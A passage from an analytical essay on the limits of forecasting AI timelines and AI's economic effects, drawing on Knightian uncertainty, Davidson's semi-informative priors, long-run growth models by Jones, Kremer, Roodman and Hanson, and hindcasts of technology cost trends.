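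A consistent person also needs a list of the possible outcomes. datascienceconfidential's *Reading ‘Radical Uncertainty’* (2026) describes Knight's risk as not knowing which outcome on a list will occur, and his uncertainty as not knowing the list. A bookmaker before the World Cup is in between, able to list every possible result but still having to work out the probabilities. A timeline with a well-defined target belongs in this middle group, because AI will pass the threshold either in some year or never. The effects of AI on society are much harder to list. Kay and King's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of impact than against forecasts of a date, although Keynes's example of the copper price shows that a complete list of outcomes doesn't provide their probabilities.

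datascienceconfidential also objects to the idea of a true probability that forecasters try and fail to find. A probability expresses what someone doesn't know, given a model, and people who are ignorant of different things can reasonably give different numbers. This makes it wrong to call a probability meaningless. It leaves open whether the model is any good, which is what anyone relying on a timeline wants to know.

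The post includes a small test of Kay and King's advice. The world has four states with probabilities of 1/30, 2/30, 27/30 and 0, and only the first two have ever occurred. A forecaster who relies only on the record gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A cautious planner gives half to the likelier of the two and, guessing badly, the other half to the impossible state. On a score where 1 is perfect, the planner gets −0.25 and the forecaster −0.26. A forecaster who instead reserves half the probability for the two unseen states, split equally, scores 0.43. The example is artificial, as its author says, but in it a probability forecast that leaves room for surprises does better than giving up on probabilities.

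### Scoring forecasts of one-off events

A single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but if only 40 of a hundred events forecast at 70% happen, the forecaster was overconfident. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who answers 80% or 20%, and favors the correct outcome 80% of the time, averages 0.16.

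The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasters in this way for twenty years. In his tournaments, the best forecasters did clearly better than chance on political and economic questions, most of which were settled within about a year. Many of the events were one-offs in Knight's sense, but Tetlock argues that even these belong to wider classes. For example, no country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit would also have been an instance of a failed negotiation and of a forced currency conversion.

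Knight anticipated the method when he wrote that one can group the judgements of the same person across all sorts of situations, as well as grouping similar situations, and ask how often that person is right. A forecaster's record can therefore also satisfy premise 1, because it can support a probability even when the event has no close precedents.

Tetlock's results support confidence only in forecasts like the ones he studied. Knight himself limited a person's powers to "a more or less defined field of prediction". Skill at questions that resolve within a year is weak evidence of skill at questions about 2045, because slow changes and structural breaks have far more time to affect the outcome. Tetlock's results therefore count against a sweeping version of premise 3, but they don't show that anyone can predict when a distant technology will arrive.

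### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some analysts still quantify the uncertainty mathematically, but with a range instead of a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If the three hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one face is certain to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures the observer's ignorance, and it would disappear if the observer could see every face.

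Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The sets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 25%, because in each the first number is a quarter of the sum of the first two. Someone who hears only "25%" can't tell whether the expert thinks she has the full picture and the event probably won't happen, as in the first set, or has almost no evidence either way, as in the second.

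A range suits AI timelines because it shows how much of the answer comes from evidence. It also avoids the false precision Kay complains about while still giving decision-makers numbers. But for AI, the ends of the range come from the same experts whose single probabilities are in doubt. A wide range may also fail to settle a decision. If the power company puts the chance of growth between 5% and 60%, the 10% it needs lies inside the range, and it must use another rule to decide, such as preparing for the worst case.

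### The argument applied to AI

In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a lecture given in the week of Britain's 2025 budget, King said that stationary processes with known probability distributions cannot describe the rise and fall of technologies. His example was AI, which people can imagine in general terms without being able to predict its path. He offered no data on AI's progress, and a forecaster who does not know which methods will succeed can still find that capability grows at a steady pace.

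The columnist Clive Crook applied King's idea to the American economy in *Investors are flying blind into the 'golden age'* (The Star, 2025). He argued that economic models rest on data that include nothing like the arrival of AI combined with upheavals in trade, budget and monetary policy. Anyone who claims to know where this combination will lead, he wrote, "is either lying or deluded". Yet he also called it "unlikely" that AI already explained why output was growing while unemployment rose. He was willing to judge probabilities about the present, where he had some evidence, but not about the future.

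The most detailed version of the argument concerns catastrophe and comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and that all three are missing for human extinction caused by AI.

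They first consider estimating risk from past cases. Insurers who choose different sets of past drivers might get estimates of accident risk that differ by 20%, which is close enough for setting premiums. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither indicates whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that a trend in deaths caused by today's AI would describe a different technology from superintelligent AI.

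Theory can sometimes support a forecast when there are no past cases. Astronomers have never observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller ones because the relation between size and frequency is physical. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. They mention attempts to estimate how much computation general AI would need from the computation in a human brain, but consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than the astronomers'.

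Without either basis, estimates vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 0.38%. The experts' 75th-percentile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument.

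A track record can't settle the disagreement, because errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. That figure applies if the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the same calculation gives roughly 100,000, which is still more than any human forecaster could make.

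Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on AI Snake Oil, where the essay also appeared. He argued that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make matters worse. He would prefer policies that help across a range of estimates. This is a fair objection to basing policy on ignorance, but it concedes that the forecasts are unreliable. Other defenders of forecasting argue that stating a probability makes people accountable because it can be scored later, whereas someone who writes "a serious risk" commits to very little.

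Narayanan and Kapoor aimed their argument at public policy and said that forecasts may still be useful to companies. The argument is weaker against timeline forecasts than against extinction forecasts. A forecast that AI will reach some capability by 2030 rarely involves a one-in-a-million probability, and forecasters can test their methods on intermediate results every year. The lack of similar cases remains a problem for distant targets, since no one has seen general AI developed before.

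### A timeline from almost no data

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson examined what a forecaster could say about general AI while knowing almost nothing except that many people had tried to build it and failed. He started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for repeated trials, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes.

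The rule goes badly wrong at the start, when n is zero and it gives a 50% chance. A forecaster who applied it in 1956, when AI research began as a field, would have expected general AI within a decade with a probability of 91%. Davidson's generalisation lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point:

chance on the next trial = v / (v/f + n).

Here f is the probability of success on the first trial, and v is the number of what Davidson calls virtual successes. The larger v is, the less a given number of failures lowers the forecaster's probability below f. With f = 1/2 and v = 1, the formula reduces to Laplace's rule.

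Suppose each calendar year is one trial, with f = 1/300 and v = 1. The 65 years from 1956 to 2020 were all failures, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(300 + 65), or 0.27%. This chance falls slightly with each further failure. The chance of at least one success in the m years after n failures is m/(1/f − 1 + n + m). For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, that is 16/380, or 4.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

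| First-trial probability | Success within 16 years, before any failures | Success in 2021–2036, after 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-five years of failure change the answer completely with Laplace's starting point, but much less with the lower starting points. In those cases, the result mostly reflects the number the forecaster put in.

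Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) puts the probability of general AI at about 8% by 2036 and at 20% by 2100. Other plausible choices gave a range of 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. Davidson also tried versions in which general AI requires several separate successes or might be impossible.

The method makes a strong assumption about trends, though it appears to make none. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that it treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance, but not the chance itself. The process is therefore stationary, and progress short of the goal doesn't affect the forecast. If general AI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, its chance of arriving by 2036 would be 2.9% in the example, however much AI systems had improved since 2020. A forecaster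 who wanted to account for that improvement would have to add it as separate evidence.

Davidson's other definitions of a trial partly relax this assumption by counting years of work by researchers, or computing power used to develop AI, instead of calendar years. If the number of researchers doubles every eight years, the next eight years contain as much research as all the years before, so the chance per calendar year rises. But the chance per unit of research still has to stay constant, so King's objection now applies to the assumption that the relation between inputs and results is stable.

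Critics have objected to the starting point. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method "useless", arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so nobody can give one a sensible probability or use it to infer the chances of later trials. The table gives this objection some support, because moving f from 1/1,000 to 1/100 makes the answer six times larger and little evidence favors either value. Davidson's published range does at least show how much the answer depends on this choice.

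Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the method puts general AI too far away. More people become interested in when AI will arrive as it approaches, so someone picked at random from all of them probably lives close to its arrival. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling. To use this argument, a forecaster has to decide who counts as interested, and that choice has no firmer basis than the choice of a first-trial probability.

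## What long-run economic data say about stable growth

Economists have argued for decades about whether growth is a stable process, and their records are far longer than any record of AI progress. Since the late nineteenth century, output per person in the United States has grown by a little under 2% a year, with no obvious lasting change of pace. World output, however, has grown faster and faster over the past ten thousand years. Extending the American trend to 2050 gives output per person about 50% higher than it is now, while fitting an accelerating curve to the world record gives infinite output at about the same date.

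### A century of steady American growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagines an economist in 1929 who plots the logarithm of American output per person since 1880, fits a straight line and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5% too high, even though the intervening 58 years included the Depression and a world war. Growth averaged 1.81% a year up to 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

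That miss is small for such an erratic series. Jones's standard errors imply that yearly growth had a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If output per person had followed a random walk with drift, with permanent shocks of that size, the error of a 58-year forecast based on 49 yearly steps would have had a standard deviation of about 0.45 in log units, and the forecast would have landed within 5% of the truth less than one time in ten. The record looks more like a trend-stationary series. Perron's tests treated the 1929 crash as a lasting drop in level, but on Jones's chart the economy had recovered from nearly all of that drop by 1987.

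Jones chose his example knowing the outcome, so he also ran formal tests on yearly growth from 1880 to 1987. None detected a change in the average. When he searched for a break at an unknown date, the strongest candidate was 1933, but its test statistic was 2.14, and significance at even the lenient 15% level required 6.17. The tests were not very precise, though. Average growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.9 points. On that evidence alone, underlying growth could have doubled or nearly stopped. The interval treats each year's shock as independent, so it is too wide if shocks fade. However, AI forecasters have only a small fraction of Jones's hundred years of data.

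*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) estimates growth at 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970, and describes the constant trend as only an approximation. Over fifty years, that difference changes income by about a quarter.

Other rich countries had clearer breaks, mostly around the Second World War. Of the fourteen that Jones examined, six grew significantly faster in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929: Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Japan's average growth rate rose by four percentage points, so extending its 1929 trend would have given a much worse forecast than extending America's. Japan's growth then slowed over the following decades. War had severely affected all six countries except Australia. Jones suggests that new factories and buildings earned unusually high returns where so many had been destroyed, which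 would explain why the faster growth wore off.

### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Jones used the steady American trend to test theories in which research drives growth. In the simplest version of the models that Paul Romer and others had proposed,

growth rate of knowledge = δ·L,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. According to the equation, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. It showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit, but pooling the four countries would not rescue the equation because research had expanded in all of them.

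Jones's remedy was to let the stock of knowledge, A, affect how hard further progress is:

growth rate of knowledge = δ·L / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in knowledge takes more researchers than the last. Knowledge can then grow at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If that number grows at rate n, knowledge grows at rate n/(1−φ) in the long run. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, knowledge grows by 2% a year.

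On this account, steady growth in the US required an exponentially growing research effort. Growth would slow if the number of researchers levelled off, and it would speed up if AI systems could do the same research and their number grew faster than the population.

The explanation is incomplete. In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, so slower population growth should eventually mean slower economic growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed fairly steady. The rising share of people who work in research may have offset the slowdown in population growth so far, but that share can't rise forever.

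### Acceleration over ten thousand years

The same kind of equation produces accelerating growth if population depends on technology. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that before modern times better techniques led to more people instead of richer ones. A new crop fed a larger population, the larger population had more ideas, and those ideas fed still more people. The growth rate therefore rose with the size of the population. In symbols,

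dy/dt = s·y^(1+B),

where y is population or output, s sets the pace and B is the strength of the feedback. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. With B equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

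Kremer fitted the equation to population estimates that run from a million years ago to 1960. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of B were 1.03 and 1.22 in two versions. Kremer also tested his theory without a time series, by comparing Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans reached the other three, the larger landmasses had more advanced technology and denser populations, as his theory predicts. But he compared only a handful of places, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

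This kind of curve has already produced one failed forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of population data and calculated, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Richer people had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth.

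In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of separate growth modes. He fitted world output over two million years with a few exponentials, each of which started small and eventually outgrew the one before. In one version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each transition therefore made growth between 140 and 250 times faster. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that such a mode might begin within a century.

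He had only two transitions to extrapolate from. His industrial mode also grows faster than recent data show, since world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Some of that gap arises because the economist Brad De Long had adjusted his data upward to reflect better and more varied goods.

### Adding chance to the accelerating curve

Roodman wanted a version of the hyperbolic curve in which shocks affect later growth. An epidemic that kills many people also removes the ideas they would have had, so its effects spread through the centuries that follow. His equation for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is

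dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW.

The first term is the feedback in Kremer's model. The second allows for steady losses, such as lost knowledge, if δ is negative. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant, scaled by σ. Roodman chose the square-root form because it lets him solve the equation exactly. He acknowledges that this form may misrepresent how random history has been.

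His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, annual output rises from $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. In the fitted model, starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the 95% confidence interval for that median is plus or minus 16 years. The probability that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69.

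These figures assume that the equation is correct. Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to the data before each date and checking where the actual outcome fell in the range it predicted. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the outcomes for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The last four outcomes, all since 1990, were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered randomly over time. The consecutive high results and later low ones suggest that industrialisation raised growth more abruptly than the model allows, and that growth has since failed to accelerate as the model predicts.

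The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that world output was growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, so adding 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. If the date kept moving at that rate, a forecaster in 2069 would still put infinite output about 20 years away.

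The projected date also depends on the choice of data. De Long's series to 2000 gives 2022, which has already passed. Using annual figures after 1950 in Roodman's series, instead of figures at ten-year intervals, and adding estimates from before 10,000 BCE gives 2060. World population alone gives 2175. The model fits output per person so badly that its median path explodes before 6600 BCE.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could surge or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output. In one simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up, and output took off and then fell to almost nothing.

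### Whether the early data can settle the matter

If economic growth has followed a smooth hyperbolic curve, it should already have been speeding up between 10,000 BCE and 1500. It need not have been if growth instead rose in a few sudden jumps, one of which was the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found the evidence for those centuries too weak to support the hyperbolic curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the figures that Roodman also uses, defended their method but joked that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky.

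Small errors in population estimates are enough to erase the apparent acceleration in growth. The standard figures are about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. These imply that population doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and every 1,130 years after. If the true figure for 1 CE was 255 million, 1.5 times the standard estimate, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed.

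The output figures are weaker still, because they also depend on estimates of income per person. De Long estimated incomes in the distant past by applying a relation between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman rejected that method, but he filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Under that assumption, average income fell slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy, but part of that pattern may come from how he built the series.

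The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the figures for 1 to 1500 removes only one of several points in favour of acceleration. Growth clearly sped up over a long period since 1500, when the data are best, and a few constant growth rates fit that badly. A model with three growth rates and two transition dates also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano thought random shocks to a smoothly accelerating process could produce bursts like those in the archaeological records Garfinkel had collected.

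In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Output reaches infinity in the model for any B above zero, so rejecting a value of 1 doesn't count against Roodman's estimate of 0.55. But he accepted that growth may speed up in episodes and that these may all be over. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

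Garfinkel's criticism is strongest against using the curve to predict a date. The 2047 estimate depends on a stable relation between output and growth, and most of the data from before 1500 are too poor to test that relation. But the criticism does not show that growth will stay steady, because on the step-change view the growth rate increased manyfold within a few centuries. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such changes happen.

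### How wide economists' own forecasts are

Most long-run forecasts by economists assume no such jump, but their ranges are still wide. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of experts on growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 with a statistical forecast based on past growth. The experts' central estimate was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly normal, growth has an 80% chance of falling between 0.7% and 3.5% a year. Over 90 years, output per person would nearly double at the low rate and grow to about 22 times its starting level at the high rate.

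*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) used more data, modelling 113 countries together from 1900 to 2017 so that each country's history informed the forecasts for the others. The ranges were narrower than when each country was forecast alone, but the hundred-year forecasts were still very uncertain.

These forecasts give little reason for confidence in AI timelines. These economists have a century of income data from many countries and mostly assume that income will keep behaving as it has, yet they still can't say whether it will double or rise twentyfold. Growth several times faster than any on record would fall far outside their ranges, so a forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to estimate its probability from other evidence.

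### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

Forecasts of AI's economic impact differ mainly in whether they treat AI as one more technology within the existing trend or as something that would change how growth works. Daron Acemoglu kept to the existing pattern in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work:

- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
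- Using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 14%.

The product is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the dispute is about the inputs. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same method would give a gain of about 25% over ten years, which would more than double American growth. Acemoglu took his figures from studies of what AI could do around 2023, and his estimate assumes that ability stays roughly fixed for a decade. He also left out any effect of AI on the pace of research. His estimate is a reasonable forecast of what those systems would contribute, but we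 can learn little from it about systems that can do most of a researcher's job.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy would raise growth about tenfold. Its main argument is that people can use the proceeds of growth to build more AI workers, whereas richer societies do not produce more human workers. This would restore the feedback loop that existed before birth rates fell, when more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas that raised output.

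In Roodman's equations, whether growth can explode depends heavily on that loop. His model includes a number, also written φ, for how each advance in technology affects the returns to further research. Applying his method to American data from 1930 to 2015 gives a φ of about −3, meaning that once technology has doubled, the same investment produces only an eighth as much new technology. In his illustrative economy, growth can still explode as long as φ is above −9, because output is also invested in more people, skills and machines. If population instead grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output, the same formula puts the threshold at about −1.6, so a φ of −3 gives steady growth.

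These thresholds come from a simple model with invented values for several inputs, so they show what the answer depends on but are not a forecast. The model also assumes that plenty of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. In practice, shortages of energy or materials, or tasks that only people can do, might limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks like these and slow automation. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive and explosive growth plausible, but they did not think anyone could be highly confident of it.

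### What would distinguish these views

An explosion in growth would show up quickly in national growth figures, but smaller changes would take longer to detect. Suppose that yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A permanent rise of ten points would stand out in the first year, while a rise of one point would take about 15 years to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. A rise of 0.07 points, as Acemoglu estimates, would take more than three thousand years, so growth figures can't practically be used to test his estimate.

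The hyperbolic model is easier to check. With B at 0.55, every doubling of world output should raise its growth rate by nearly half. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019 without such a rise in its growth rate. Another doubling at the same pace would be strong evidence that the old relation no longer holds. It would be weaker evidence against Hanson's view, because a growth mode can stay steady for a long time before a faster one overtakes it.

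A fast-growing sector can also have little effect on total growth until late. Christiano gave the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If such a sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year. After seven years, it is about 13% of the economy's original size and adds more than ten points a year. Data on output and investment in the most automated industries would therefore give much earlier warning than national totals.

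William Nordhaus looked for warnings of this kind in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth accelerates without limit only if computing can readily replace other inputs. If it can, businesses should spend a growing share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, and a growing share of national income should go to the owners of capital rather than workers. If it can't, cheap computing takes a shrinking share of spending, and whatever remains scarce holds growth back. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data mostly predate the current generation of AI, so the result describes how earlier computers affected the economy. The same tests on newer data could show whether AI is replacing labour more readily than those computers did. A rising capital share alone would not be enough to show this, since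 weaker unions or less competition between firms could also cause it. But those causes would not easily explain a rise that came with faster productivity growth and more spending on computing.

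## What the records of other technologies show

National economies provide only a few long series for testing a growth model. Technologies are a better test of trend extrapolation because dozens of them have cost records that span decades. In a hindcast, a researcher makes a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then scores it against what happened.

### Forecasting 53 technologies from their own past

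*How predictable is technological progress?*, by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, introduced the random-walk error formula and tests it in this way. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost records, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They chose technologies mainly because data existed, so the collection covers transistors, solar panels, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book.

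They then dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year in their data. Dropping these technologies makes extrapolation look safer than it is. If a technology became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, it could fail the significance test and be excluded. But a forecaster at the end of the first ten years could not have known to exclude it, and extending its trend would have given a bad forecast.

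In their model, the logarithm of each technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. For solar modules, the drift was −0.10 a year and the typical yearly shock was 0.15. The price therefore fell by about 10% in an average year, but a fall of 22% or a rise of 5% was not unusual.

For each hindcast, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from six consecutive years of data and extended it by up to 20 years. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To compare errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors, they divided each error by the size of that technology's recent yearly shocks.

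The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore used the variant in which part of each shock recurs the next year:

change in log cost = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1),

where μ is the drift, v(t) is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that recurs. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones closely at almost every distance from one year to 20, and their distribution had roughly the predicted shape.

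They chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, which weakens this result. Estimates from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, which implied smaller errors than the real ones. The higher value may be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as rates of progress that change over time. But a single value might easily have failed to fit all 20 distances at once.

Farmer and Lafond also checked stability more directly, by increasing the number of past changes behind each forecast from four to 16. The errors shrank roughly as they would if the drift were constant. They acknowledge that some of their technologies had clear structural breaks. The errors include the effects of those breaks, which were not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless.

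The evidence is much thinner for distant forecasts. Going by the record lengths in the paper, only nine technologies had enough data for a 20-year hindcast, and American milk alone accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern, but nine technologies are a small sample. At longer distances, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

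### Two solar forecasts, checked

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Extending the trend gives about $0.45 in 2019 and $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be above the 2013 price. Their formula gives a 95% range for 2019 of about $0.16 to $1.27. The actual price that year was $0.38 according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, or about $0.34 after adjusting for inflation. Prices fell a little faster than the central forecast, by half a standard deviation.

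An earlier forecast covered the cost of solar electricity, which also depends on installation, land and finance. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) expected electricity from home systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They noted that electricity from large plants cost about two-thirds as much, so their forecast implies a little over 2 cents for large plants in 2025. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the actual figure at 4.4 cents, which is higher than forecast even after allowing for inflation, but within the forecast's wide error range.

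IRENA reports that the cost of solar electricity did not fall in 2025 and describes renewable costs as "stabilising". One flat year is weak evidence of a break. If electricity costs behaved like module prices, with a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15, they would stay flat or rise in about one year in four.

Trend forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert and trend-based forecasts for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how quickly costs would fall.

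### Progress with time or with production

These forecasts assume that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Researchers call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, although his own prediction was about the number of components on a chip. The main alternative comes from Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in 1936. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. In symbols,

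Moore: log cost = a − b·t
Wright: log cost = a − w·log(cumulative production).

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to test six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too, as the economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% every two years, and a forecast based on time matches one based on cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every technology in their data.

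Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison using random-walk versions of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, most of them from the earlier comparison. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. They also found that the best value of the parameter for recurring shocks changed with the amount of past data and how far ahead they forecast. They took this as a sign that the process was not fully stationary or that the model was wrong in some way.

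The laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If cumulative production in the example starts to double every four years instead of two, Moore's law still predicts a 20% fall in costs every two years, while Wright's predicts one every four. Moore's law assumes a constant growth rate, and Wright's assumes a constant relation between inputs and results. Production rarely changed pace in these records, so they provide little evidence about which assumption would hold after such a change. Lafond and colleagues add that the records do not establish that higher production lowers costs. Lower costs may also increase production, since cheaper products sell more. AI forecasters have the same trouble separating the effects of time and inputs while computing power grows steadily.

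### What continued and what slowed in computer chips

Moore's original trend, the most famous example of steady technological progress, slowed early on. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components per chip at first doubled every year, then every 18 months and later every two years.

The slower trend lasted. Zhang and colleagues, whose work the 2024 review describes, fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the predicted range, but forecasting four years is an easy test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

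A typical technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits, which produces an S-shaped curve. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, decades of exponential growth in computing came from many such curves added together. Growth stays exponential only if new methods keep arriving as the old ones reach their limits. Extending the trend therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding replacements about as often as they have in the past. Knowing the limits of today's method is not enough to predict when the trend will end.

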